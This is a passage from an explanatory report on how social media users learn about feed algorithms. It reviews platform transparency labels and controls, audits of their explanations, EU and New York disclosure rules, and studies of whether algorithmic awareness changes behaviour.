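A larger trial could provide better evidence. *Digital Literacy and Well-Being* is a registered plan for a randomised trial of about 700 pupils aged 12 to 17 in Spain, with workshops scheduled between October 2025 and February 2026. The registry lists the trial as in development, and the plan contains no findings. The workshops also cover privacy, emotions and ethics, so a general improvement in well-being wouldn't show whether pupils had learned anything about algorithms.

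The trial assigns at least some pupils by whole class, which makes 700 a less impressive number than it seems. Pupils in one class share a teacher and talk to each other, so their results tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this with a simple formula:

effective number of pupils = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of pupils, m is the class size and ρ (rho) measures how alike classmates' results are, from 0 (no more alike than those of pupils in different classes) to 1 (identical). With classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, both invented for illustration, 700 pupils assigned by class would provide about as much information as 206 assigned individually.

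Knowledge can go out of date even when people remember it well. The exact weights in X's code were outdated within months, but it was still true that X gives different reactions different weights, and knowing that is likely to remain useful for longer.

General ideas should also transfer better between services, though there is little direct evidence. The Finnish pupils applied what they learned on a simulator to questions about Instagram, but the simulator closely resembled Instagram. Awareness doesn't automatically extend to every service, since the American college students were more aware of algorithms in online shopping than in search. People can also overgeneralize, like the Costa Rican student who thought that YouTube, Spotify and Netflix shared one algorithm.

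Most large feeds and shops record what users do, and other people's behaviour affects what each user sees. Some evidence suggests that watching a TikTok video to the end brings more of the same, but a learner would have to test this again on a news site. A better study of transfer would teach people with one service, then ask them months later to predict what a very different one will do.

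## What do platforms tell users, and what must they tell them?

A recommended post on Instagram can carry a small label such as "From Running". According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, updated June 2026), the label marks posts that Instagram recommended because of an interest on the user's list. A viewer can learn from the label that a program chose the post and one reason why, but not what made Instagram think the viewer likes running.

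Far more people see labels like this than will ever take a class on algorithms. What they can learn from the labels depends on what companies disclose and whether it is true.

### Reasons for a single item

TikTok users can see a list of reasons why they got a particular video by opening the share panel and tapping a question mark called "Why this video", as TikTok (2022) explained when it introduced the feature.

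Facebook has a similar notice for adverts, which lists choices the advertiser made, such as an age range or an interest. Businesses can also give Facebook their customers' email addresses or phone numbers to find those people on the site. In *Why Am I Seeing This?* (2019), Meta promised that the notice would include when the business uploaded this information. Someone who suspects their phone is listening could discover from such a notice that a shop had given Facebook their email address.

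### Lists of interests and requests in plain words

"Your Algorithm" is a panel in Meta's apps that shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics they seem to like and lets them add or remove topics. Instagram introduced it for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. The initial topics are based on what the person has done in the app, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026).

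In October, Facebook began letting users type what they want to see more or less of. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Social Media Today, 2026) reports that Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested". *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Meta's promise that recommendations will adapt within the same session.

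If changes take effect at once, users will find it easier to learn what the control does. Someone who asks for less football and immediately sees less of it has fewer other explanations to consider than someone who waits a week. But Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that Meta gives newly added topics extra weight for a limited period. A user who adds gardening may get a burst of gardening posts that later fades, and could wrongly decide that the control has stopped working.

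The name "Your Algorithm" also overstates what the panel reveals. Its list of topics shows what the company has inferred about a person, but not which actions led to each inference or how much each topic affects the ranking compared with other factors.

Threads, Meta's text-based app, has a more public version, in which users write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and name what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) says that the request changes the feed for three days, and that other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. The feature started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. The request has to be public, so it is a poor way to ask for fewer posts about private matters such as an illness or a divorce.

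In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, the head of Threads, Connor Hayes, promised a line of text on posts shown because of a request. He also said that engaging with those posts should cause the main algorithm to keep showing them, so a user who taps on everything during the three days a request lasts may change their feed for much longer.

TikTok's "Manage Topics" lets people adjust how often they see each of more than ten broad subjects, such as travel or sport. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) warns that the settings won't remove a topic entirely. The company also announced a keyword filter that uses AI to catch synonyms and shows users which extra words it is blocking. This filter could have helped the user who tried to filter out wedding videos, and the list of extra words would have shown them how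 it works.

### Descriptions of the whole system

Meta also publishes "system cards", web pages that describe how its ranking systems work. One of them, *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes four steps: gathering public posts, considering signals about them, making predictions and ranking the results. It also lists some of the predictions and the signals used for each. Facebook predicts, for example, how long a user will look at a post, whether they will share it privately on another platform and whether they will take a screenshot. One signal for the screenshot prediction is a list of the accounts whose posts the user has taken screenshots of in the past 180 days.

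Few users would guess that screenshots count, so users could learn something about the data from the card. They would learn less about the aim. According to the card, posts rank higher when the system predicts they will provide more "value", but the card gives no weights, so a reader can't tell what Meta means by value. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives a more concrete account of companies' aims, in which companies tune feeds for outcomes such as how long people stay, how much they engage and whether they return, with priorities that depend partly on how each company earns money.

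The card is also hard to read in places. It lists some signals twice, and another is garbled ("How long have you been seen the triggered post"). It covers only recommended posts, so anyone wondering about a friend's missing post has to find a separate card.

X does almost the opposite by publishing code that reveals the weights, but the predictions come from a neural network that no list of signals describes. Someone who studied both companies' disclosures would still struggle to work out why they were shown a particular post.

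| Disclosure | Which data? | What aim? | Why this item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "From Running" label (Instagram) | One inferred interest | No | In part |
| "Your Algorithm" (Instagram, Facebook) | Inferred topics, but not the actions behind them | No | No |
| Note on posts after a "Dear Algo" request (Threads) | The request | No | Yes, the user asked for it |
| "Manage Topics" (TikTok) | The user's settings | No | No |
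| "Why this video" (TikTok) | Kinds of activity | No | It lists reasons |
| "Why am I seeing this ad?" (Facebook) | Some | No | It lists the advertiser's choices |
| System card (Meta) | Many signals | Vaguely | No |
| Published code (X) | In general | Yes, through the weights | No |

Anyone who reads one of these can become aware that an algorithm is being used. But none of them explains both what the ranking is meant to achieve and why a particular result appeared. A user would need both to understand, for example, why a stranger's video had replaced a friend's post.

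### Many taps away

*Behind the Feed*, the classification of transparency cues, covers six mobile apps: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. A cue is anything on the screen that refers to a decision about ranking, advertising or moderation and offers a reason, a source or something to do about it. Haoze Guo and Ziqi Wei recorded 210 cues and how many actions it took to reach each one.

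Users could see labels on the post itself without tapping. Cues in menus and information panels took a median of two taps to reach, those on settings pages four, and those on policy pages five. Nearly half of the cues were in menus or panels, and only 18% were visible beside the item they concerned.

| What the cue concerned | Cues | Visible beside the item | Linked to a record the user could check | Offered a way to contest the decision |
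|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation and related decisions | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

The ranking of ordinary posts, which affects everything in a feed, therefore has the least visible cues. Guo and Wei attribute advertising's lead partly to its better-established disclosure systems, including public archives of adverts.

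The percentages are shares of cues and don't reflect how often users see each one. A "Sponsored" label may appear on every tenth post, while a policy page may go unread for years, yet the table counts them equally. Interfaces also differ between countries and accounts, so the figures describe only the versions studied. Guo and Wei didn't check whether the cues were accurate or whether anyone understood them.

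They found that only 9% of all cues included a statement of what a control would change or for how long. Dear Algo's stated three-day duration and TikTok's warning about topics are examples. Meta's card, by contrast, describes the effect of "Show more" only as temporary. A user who expects a permanent change may draw the wrong conclusion when the old posts return.

Companies know that people overlook these tools. According to Social Media Today's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026), Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described several ways to make "Your Algorithm" easier to find in June 2026. One would let users open it by pulling down the home screen.

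### False reasons

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested TikTok's "Why this video" notices with automated accounts. The researchers controlled everything these accounts did, so they could compare the reasons TikTok gave with the accounts' actual activity. One account had never commented on anything, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account.

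An ordinary user would rarely catch this mistake, because most people have commented on something and can't remember every comment. A user who believed the notice might try to change the feed by not commenting, and would then blame themselves or the delay when it stayed the same. The false reason could thus create a folk theory that the company seems to endorse.

Mousavi and colleagues also found that some general reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation. These may well be true, but a reason given for every video can't explain why TikTok showed one rather than another. The audit dates from 2024 at the latest, so TikTok may have corrected the notices since. It is still good evidence that a company can publish explanations that are specific, personal and false, and that outsiders may need to build fake accounts to discover this.

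### True reasons that explain little

Facebook's notices about adverts have a different weakness, which is that they are often too general. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) collected 3,868 adverts and their explanations from 201 Facebook users. Some adverts were clearly local, for example because they named a town or gave a local phone number. For 67% of these, the explanation gave only general facts, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach people over 18 in the United States. For another 17% it mentioned an interest, and for 16% some online activity.

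Such an explanation fits every adult in the country, so it can't account for a dentist's advert reaching people who live near the dentist. Castleman and Korolova think the likely cause is a change in how Meta sells advertising. Advertisers used to describe the people they wanted, but now they can leave the choice to Meta's software, which uses past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar users. The notice then accurately shows that the advertiser set almost no criteria, but it doesn't mention the software that chose who would see the advert. The researchers couldn't tell which adverts used the newer method, so this remains an inference.

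They also tested Facebook's "See less" setting, which lets people choose to see less of a topic. They asked a random half of the participants to use it for either parenting or weight control. They collected adverts once before this and twice after, about a week apart. The table gives the average share of adverts on the topic in the first and last rounds, counting partly related adverts as half.

| Topic | Used "See less" | Did not use it |
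|---|---|---|
| Parenting | 16.3% → 13.9% | 13.0% → 19.1% |
| Weight control | 3.8% → 11.4% | 2.9% → 16.1% |

By the last round, people who had used the control saw between a quarter and a third fewer adverts on the topic than those who hadn't, for both parenting and weight control. Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, because the changes in the two groups did not differ significantly. That conclusion is too strong for the size of the sample. Only 46 people used the control for parenting and 28 for weight control, and each contributed about seven adverts per round, which is too little data to distinguish a control that does nothing from one that removes a quarter of the adverts.

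The rise in weight-control adverts probably has a simpler cause. Most participants had seen no adverts on their topic at first, so the researchers asked them to visit the websites of companies such as Weight Watchers, which report visits to Meta. Facebook promises that after someone taps "See less", advertisers can't target them by interest in the topic, but it doesn't promise to stop companies from targeting people who have visited their sites. A good explanation could teach users this difference, but most explanations for the adverts that still arrived on the topic were general.

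The control may also work less well for the people most likely to need it. Among those who used it for parenting, the figure rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45 but fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for the others. This result only just passed the researchers' fairly lenient threshold after they corrected for testing several comparisons, and they found no such difference for weight control.

TikTok users have also reported that "Not interested" didn't stop the app from recommending more of the same, according to earlier research cited in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mobile app. The people Vera and Ghosh interviewed described the same problem.

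### What users make of the notices

In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to judge examples of "Why am I seeing this?" explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. People with greater algorithm literacy rated the explanations more favourably, and literacy mattered more than which platform the explanation came from. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that the companies were disclosing everything.

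The audits suggest that they were right to doubt it. But the study measured opinions of explanations in invented situations, so participants couldn't check a reason against their own behaviour. A reason could get a high rating for clarity even if it was false.

People can check a list of inferred interests more easily, since they know what they like. In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, a 2023 study of Google's ad settings, participants rated the accuracy of the interests Google had assigned to them. Twenty-four said most were accurate, 22 said many were, 50 chose "somewhat", 15 "slightly" and three "not at all". The paper concludes that most people considered the interests accurate, which seems to hold only if "somewhat" counts as accurate.

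People may learn little about the algorithm even from an accurate list. A label such as "food and drink" fits almost anyone, and a person can agree with it without learning which search or purchase produced it or which adverts it leads to. People may learn more from the errors, as in Motahhare Eslami's 2018 study.

### What the law requires

Companies offer some of these notices voluntarily, while the law requires others. The main rules differ in what a user could find out:

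| Rule | What it covers | What a user could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Recommendations on online platforms | What the ranking mainly considers, and why some factors matter more |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Recommendations on the largest platforms | What they would see without profiling |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Each advert | Who is behind it, and the main reasons they received it |
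| GDPR, Article 15 | Automated decisions with serious effects | How their own data led to the result |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots and AI-generated content, among other things | That they are dealing with AI |
| New York's pricing law | Prices based on personal data | That an algorithm set the price |

The Digital Services Act, or DSA, is the European Union's main law on online platforms and has applied in full since 2024. Article 27 requires a platform to describe in plain language, in its terms and conditions, the main parameters of its recommendations. The description must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It doesn't have to include numbers, such as the weights X has published.

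This rule could give users some structural knowledge, but only if they read the terms and conditions, and someone wondering about a video is very unlikely to look there. For adverts, Article 26 requires the information to be accessible from the advert itself. The same difference appears in the taxonomy, where advertising cues were four times as likely as ranking cues to be visible beside the item. The law can't explain all of this, because many labels on adverts are older than the DSA.

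The reasons platforms must give users can still be vague. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis, raises the question of whether a platform that shows an advert to men under 30 must name that group or can say only that the choice depended on age and gender. The second explanation would also fit an advert for women over 60. The analysis also describes a notice that listed the size and growth rate of a user's employer and the user's inferred seniority but didn't explain how any of these mattered.

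Businesses that sell through platforms obtained similar rights earlier. Under a 2019 EU regulation, services such as online marketplaces had to tell sellers the main criteria for ranking offers and why those criteria mattered. Search engines had to publish a description of their main criteria. According to *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (2023), the accompanying guidelines call for more than a bare list.

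### A feed without profiling

Users may learn more from the option Article 38 requires than from a written description. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. Meta's *User Control* lists such a version among its settings, a feed of posts from followed accounts with the newest first.

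A user who switches between the chronological feed and the usual one can do roughly what participants did with FeedVis. If a friend's post appears only in the chronological feed, the user can tell, without reading any explanation, that the friend is still posting. This works only if the chronological option is easy to find and stays on. Article 27 requires platforms that offer several options to make them directly accessible from the feed.

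In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group that had complained about how Facebook and Instagram handled this choice. The apps kept returning users to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to let users in the Netherlands make a lasting choice, and Meta said it would appeal.

The largest platforms must also pay for yearly independent audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares how auditors checked the recommendation settings. At YouTube, auditors from EY inspected recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an effect. At TikTok, KPMG reported that it couldn't obtain enough evidence to determine whether the settings had worked properly throughout the audit period. The paper criticises the audits for overlooking how users experience the settings, which means a setting can pass even if hardly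 anyone finds or understands it.

The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover, as *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) notes. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned the paid blue checkmark, the archive of adverts and researchers' access to data, not how X explains its feed to users.

### The right to an explanation

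The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this includes. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, which began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated them a poor risk.

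The court ruled that such a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must submit them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

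The ruling fits the experimental evidence quite well. The apartment price experiment showed that even a complete formula can fail to inform people. An answer such as "with two more years at your present address, you would have passed" is easier to use. It also identifies which attribute to change, which participants in the wine and mushroom experiment found hard to work out for themselves. But people can easily overgeneralize from it, as they can from other explanations of a single result.

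This right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are made without meaningful human involvement. Refusing someone a contract can qualify, and so could automatically suspending a driver's account. The order of posts in a feed wouldn't normally qualify, so a user whose friend's posts have disappeared can't rely on the ruling to find out why.

### Notices about chatbots and prices

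Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is about making people aware of AI. Since August 2026, companies have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies must also disclose deepfakes and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, though a 2026 amendment gave them more time to mark content from existing systems. The article doesn't require companies to explain how a chatbot selects its sources or to disclose that AI ranked a feed. It could therefore help someone who types a request into Facebook's new prompt recognise that an AI is answering, but not understand how the AI changes their recommendations.

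New York's law on algorithmic pricing took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a retail association's challenge. A business that uses a customer's personal data to set an individual price generally has to display this notice near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1,000 for each violation.

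The notice appears at the moment of the decision, and users can see it without tapping anything. But a shopper who sees it beside a $24 price doesn't learn whether other people pay $20 or $28, or whether the algorithm used their postcode or past purchases. They could ask a friend to check the price of the same product, which they would have had little reason to do without the notice.

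## Does knowing more change what people do?

Lawmakers who require platforms to explain their feeds and teachers who give lessons on them hope that people who understand a feed will use it differently. These users might read recommended posts more critically, correct false ones, look for views the feed leaves out and take control of what they see.

Chung and Wihbey (2024) explain the reasoning behind this hope in *The algorithmic knowledge gap within and between countries*. People who know that a feed is based on their own past behaviour and that of similar users may realise that it mostly shows them what they already agree with. They may then be warier of false posts that suit their beliefs, and readier to act against them. People who don't know this may think the feed is a fair picture of the world and share what it contains.

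In 2021 the two researchers surveyed 5,432 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Mexico. They asked nine yes/no questions, such as whether Facebook always shows every item from the people and organisations a user follows. Average scores ranged from 5.2 in South Korea to 6.1 in the United States, compared with 4.5 for guessing. Respondents also rated how likely they were to act when they saw misinformation, for example by posting a warning, sharing opposing information or reporting the post. In all four countries, people who knew more said they were more likely to act.

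It's hard to tell how much more willing people with more knowledge are. The paper gives coefficients from 0.07 in South Korea to 2.93 in the United States. If 2.93 meant points per right answer, two more right answers would raise willingness by almost six points on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5. The direction of the link is therefore more useful than its printed size.

Knowledge also doesn't explain the differences between countries. Mexicans scored lower than Americans on the questions but were much more willing to act, averaging 3.58 against 2.82. Chung (2023), in *What's in the black box*, links knowledge to corrective action and support for restricting misinformation in the same four countries. This may not be independent evidence, since the same grant paid for both studies.

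If knowledge protects people, it protects some groups more than others. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that liberals understood algorithms better than conservatives in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that people with more education understood them better in South Korea and Mexico.

### More aware but less willing to act

In *When knowing more means doing less*, Chung (2025) found the opposite link among 348 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who were more aware of algorithms trusted what they saw on social media less, but were also less willing to correct it.

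| What people reported | Correlation with awareness and knowledge |
|---|---|
| Confidence that content is accurate and balanced | −0.40 |
| Seeing diverse viewpoints | −0.20 |
| Willingness to correct misinformation | −0.23 |
| Willingness to look for other perspectives | −0.08 (not significant) |

Awareness accounts for 16% of the variation in young adults' confidence in content, but only about 5% of the variation in their willingness to correct misinformation.

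The evidence on other perspectives is even weaker. The correlation was −0.08 among 348 people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.18 to +0.03. Chung found a negative link only after fitting a structural equation model, which estimates several connected relationships at once. In this model, more aware people thought that social media showed them fewer viewpoints, and people who thought so were less willing to look for others. Chung suggests that they may have given up. But looking for opposing views also leads feeds to show more of them, so the willingness could come first.

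The survey measured intentions at one point in time, among people who take paid online surveys. Chung acknowledges that the survey can't establish causes and that the analysis was exploratory.

It is also doubtful that the survey measured knowledge. Chung used AMCA, whose self-ratings can't show whether people are right, and added questions about the motives behind algorithms. The wording may explain part of the strongest correlation. AMCA asks people how aware they are that recommendations can carry human prejudices, and anyone who answers "completely aware" has a reason to deny that the content is balanced.

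Heavier users of social media rated their awareness lower. Chung suggests that people who grew up with feeds take them for granted, and that they may suffer from the illusion of explanatory depth. The first idea is plausible, but the second fits this result poorly, because people who overestimate their understanding should rate themselves higher.

### Why the surveys disagree

The two surveys used much the same questions about correcting misinformation, so those questions are unlikely to explain the conflict. The surveys differed in several other ways.

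| | Chung and Wihbey | Chung (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Adults of all ages in four countries | Americans aged 18 to 25 |
| Year of survey | 2021 | 2025 |
| Measure of knowledge | Nine questions with right answers | Self-ratings |
| Link with corrective action | Positive in all four countries | Negative |
| Link with heavier use | Positive in three countries, unclear in the United States | Negative |

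Country alone can't explain the disagreement, because Americans in the 2021 survey also showed the positive link. Age might explain it. If most young adults know that algorithms sort their feeds, differences in their ratings may reflect how strongly they feel about it. Among older people, a higher score may instead identify those who are comfortable online and also know how to report a post. The four years between the surveys may also matter, if people came to expect less from reporting misinformation.

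The difference in measures probably matters just as much. Someone who likes social media and understands it can score high on a test, while people who are suspicious of it may rate themselves higher. Giving both measures to the same young adults would help settle this.

Neither survey tested another possibility, that people who understand how a feed ranks posts may have a good reason not to comment on a false one. X's code gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, so arguing under a post could help it spread. Someone who knows this might say nothing, or only report the post. Because the surveys averaged commenting and reporting into one score, this informed choice would look like a lack of effort.

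Other surveys don't resolve the conflict because they measure different behaviour. Pierre and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2025), in *How Algorithmic Awareness Predicts Passive and Active Social Media Content Engagement Behavior*, surveyed 990 American adults. Those who were more aware of algorithms reported more passive engagement with social media, and those who reported more passive engagement also reported more active engagement. Greater awareness evidently wasn't associated with withdrawing from the platforms, but more engagement doesn't necessarily mean more critical use, since a user who comments more may be correcting falsehoods or spreading them.

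In *Bridging awareness and resistance*, Obreja (2024) surveyed 329 Romanian students about political, moral and religious content on TikTok. Students who were more aware of the app's algorithm tended to have more positive attitudes towards algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that awareness makes people cynical.

Studies that follow people after they learn something are rarer. Most of the Facebook users who answered a follow-up months after seeing posts that had been hidden from their feeds reported new habits, but the study had no control group. Most pupils in the Californian after-school club said they had changed little or nothing.

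### Resignation and cynicism

People often worry about their privacy but do little to protect it. In 2016, Christian Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this partly to privacy cynicism, a resigned attitude among people who feel that they know far less than companies and that nothing they do will help. Chung proposes that algorithmic cynicism works the same way, but the survey didn't measure it, so it remains a guess about why aware people were less willing to act.

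A simple formula shows how knowledge could either encourage or discourage action. Suppose a person acts when

h × p > c

where h is how much harm they think a problem does, p is the chance that their own action will help and c is the effort it takes. Someone who puts the harm at 10, the chance at 0.3 and the effort at 2 will act, because 10 × 0.3 is 3. A lesson on algorithms then persuades them that the harm is 20, but also that one person's report has only a 0.05 chance of making a difference. The product falls to 1, and they stop. If the lesson had left the chance at 0.3, the product would have risen to 6. (All these numbers are invented.)

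Whether knowing more changes what people do therefore depends mainly on what they learn about their own influence. In *When the future feels foreclosed*, a paper on resignation about AI, Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026) describe young people who are more conscious of social problems than earlier generations but see few ways to shape the future. They argue that this gap encourages frustration and cynicism.

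Resigned people may still want things to change. The Lisbon Council's *Attitudes towards social media algorithms* summarises a 2025 survey of 12-to-17-year-olds in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain, in which 68% wanted more control over their feeds and 57% said that algorithms kept them online longer than they intended. Many of these teenagers already believe that algorithms can be harmful, so controls that work may be more useful to them than lessons about the harm.

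Resignation can also be realistic. The TikTok users who kept getting videos they had tried to avoid had learned that their efforts did little. But other people keep trying. *Algorithmic flexibility and everyday resistance on e-commerce platforms* (Wang, 2026) describes creative ways online shoppers resisted what algorithms offered them, based on 27 interviews and three focus groups. *Resistance or compliance?* cites a 2021 study by Nadia Karizat and colleagues in which TikTok users deliberately clicked on videos that didn't interest them and followed a wider range of creators, because they thought the app was marginalising people like them.

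These findings are consistent if people judge their influence separately for each problem. One person can do very little about misinformation on a platform with a billion users, but can do much more about their own feed. An aware user may give up on correcting strangers and still train the app to show better recipes. None of these studies asked the same people about both misinformation and their own feeds.

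### When skill ties people to the platform

Training a feed gives a user more control over it, but may also make it harder to leave. *Resilience and disempowerment in algorithmic systems* (2026), in *New Media & Society*, refers to both in its title. It starts from the concern that adaptive recommendations reduce users' agency, which has led researchers to study how users become aware of these recommendations.

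In interviews by Kang, a communication researcher in Singapore, TikTok users described deliberately influencing the algorithm so it would serve their needs more precisely. *Becoming Intimate with Algorithms*, a study of 20 Brazilian TikTok users, similarly found that participants were highly aware of the algorithm and had strategies for "training" it. Some expressed a sense of intimacy with the algorithm as the videos came to match their emotions and experiences more closely.

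This can happen without the company tricking anyone. Someone who has spent two years teaching an app what they like has a better feed than a newcomer, and would lose it by moving to a rival. Each successful correction also gives the company more accurate data about them. But a person who stays because their well-trained feed is useful may simply be satisfied. To show dependence, researchers would have to find that skilled users stay longer than they want to or have more trouble stopping.

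There is a little evidence that awareness changes behavior. *Resistance or compliance?* cites a 2024 study by Wang and Shang in which awareness of the algorithm accounted for part of the link between people's social motives and compulsive TikTok use. But compulsive use could also produce the awareness, because compulsive users see more of the feed and have more chances to notice how it works.

Creators may be even less able to resist. *How User Understandings of Algorithmic Governance Serve to Extend the Power* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a conference talk by Nadia Urban, who analysed 179 prominent YouTube videos that claim to explain the platform's algorithm. The videos present the algorithm as something creators have to accept, and success or failure as their own responsibility. Creators learn from rewards and punishments what the algorithm favours, adapt their work and then teach others to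 do the same. Urban concludes that algorithm literacy strengthens this conditioning instead of interrupting it.

That conclusion fits the advice in these videos, which is about succeeding on YouTube, but it doesn't follow for every kind of literacy. Teaching people how YouTube earns money, or how to find videos without its recommendations, might have a different effect. We also can't tell from the videos what viewers did after watching them.

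An experiment in *Resistance or compliance?* (2025) tested whether people like content more when they think an algorithm chose it for them. The researchers showed students at a Chinese university short posts about daily life or films in random order. They told one group that an algorithm had picked the posts to suit their habits and told the other group the truth. The 68 students in the final analysis rated how much they liked the posts and wanted to see more. The average was about 5.6 out of 7 in the group that believed in the algorithm and 4.8 in the other. (The paper's text also gives the higher average as 5.36, which doesn't match its separate results for the two browsing tasks.)

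The researchers attribute part of the difference to a greater sense of power, although the evidence that the algorithm story made students feel more powerful was borderline. They also excluded seven students who answered incorrectly about how the posts had been selected, and some of these may have realised the story was false. A bigger problem is that the "aware" group believed something false. The result suggests that the idea of personalisation is attractive, but it provides little evidence about what correct knowledge does.

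People may also understand what a system does to them, dislike it and use it anyway. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs on political issues with and without AI help. Readers saw the writers as more opinionated and more competent when they had AI help, among other changes. Writers objected to many of these distortions, yet they preferred the AI-assisted text even when made aware of them. Feeds are a different technology, but their users may face a similar trade-off between convenience and control.

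### Would knowing about ranking weaken its pull?

In the experiment in *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 American Reddit users looked at screenshots of the site's popular feed, each with ten posts, and picked one to three they wanted to read more about. Each participant did this with three different feeds. The researchers rotated the posts so that the same post appeared at the top for some people and further down for others.

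People picked the top post in about 36% of the feeds and the tenth in about 24%. Moving a post from the top to the lower half of the list cut its odds of selection by about 40%. Yet when the researchers asked how people had chosen, 94% mentioned the content and only 4.6% (27 people) mentioned the position. Rank didn't noticeably change how relevant, misleading or well made people thought a post was.

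The researchers call this an implicit bias, but people could be giving an honest account of their choices. Suppose someone reads from the top and stops after finding three interesting posts. They choose each one for its content but never consider the posts further down. Knowing that an algorithm set the order would help this person only if it led them to read on. *The Ranking Effect* leaves open whether explanations would reduce the influence of a high rank.

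An older experiment with search results gives a partial answer. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries and gave them short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election. Participants said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine and then answered again. Everyone had access to the same 30 results, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate first. Some of these people also saw a banner warning that the ranking favoured that candidate, and others saw both the banner and a label on each result.

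| What people saw | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate |
|---|---|
| Biased ranking, no alert | 39.0% |
| Banner | 22.1% |
| Banner and a label on each result | 13.8% |

For every 100 people who supported the favoured candidate at the start, about 139 did so after an unmarked search, 122 after a search with the banner, and 114 after one with both the banner and the labels. The alerts also led people to click on lower results more often and spend more time on them. The alerts removed up to two-thirds of the ranking's effect, but only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated it.

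Among people who saw no alert, those who showed awareness of the bias shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. They may have taken the order of the search results as a sign of which candidate was better, or they may have read more of the one-sided pages, which would both reveal the bias and change their minds. Epstein and colleagues didn't randomly assign this awareness, so the comparison can't show that noticing the bias caused the larger shift.

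The alerts also told people much more than a general lesson on algorithms would, because they named the favoured candidate and appeared during the search. Epstein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on searches about vaccination, in which generic warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless they came with clear facts. Someone who learned months ago that programs rank their feed has at best a generic warning to remember while scrolling. Even with a better warning, they would still have to spend time on lower-ranked posts, which many people use a ranked feed to avoid.

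## How can a service be designed so that users learn?

People use a ranked feed to avoid sorting through everything themselves. A design that teaches them how the ranking works saves them less effort, and designers disagree about when this is justified.

The best argument for seamless design is that few people open a feed to study it. Feng, Koo and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences*, interviewed 24 users of four platforms, many of whom described social media as a break or a way to pass the time. *PILOT* tested a feed-building system on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds. One participant said that if social media began to feel like work, they would "just close my tab and open Reddit". Extra knowledge doesn't always help users, either. The radio listeners who learned how their service chose songs weren't measurably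 happier with their playlists.

The best case for seams, as Hamilton and colleagues describe it, is that users need room to adapt a system because designers' models of human behaviour are often too crude. Some critics add that sealing a system closes off debate people may want to have, such as over what an app shares with other companies. Designers of voting machines have another reason to show seams, because voters need some explanation of how a machine works before they can trust its count.

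Which side is right depends on the decision. Suppose a notice takes two seconds to read. Someone who watches 200 videos a day would spend nearly seven minutes reading notices if every video had one, but only two seconds if a notice appeared after a single strange video. An interruption is justified when a mistake would do real harm, the user probably won't notice it, and there is still time to act. Personalised prices and account restrictions meet these conditions, so a service should announce them unprompted. A line at the end of the feed is enough for a friend's missing posts. A dull recipe video needs no notice, because the user can see the problem and swipe past it.

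### Learning by changing one thing

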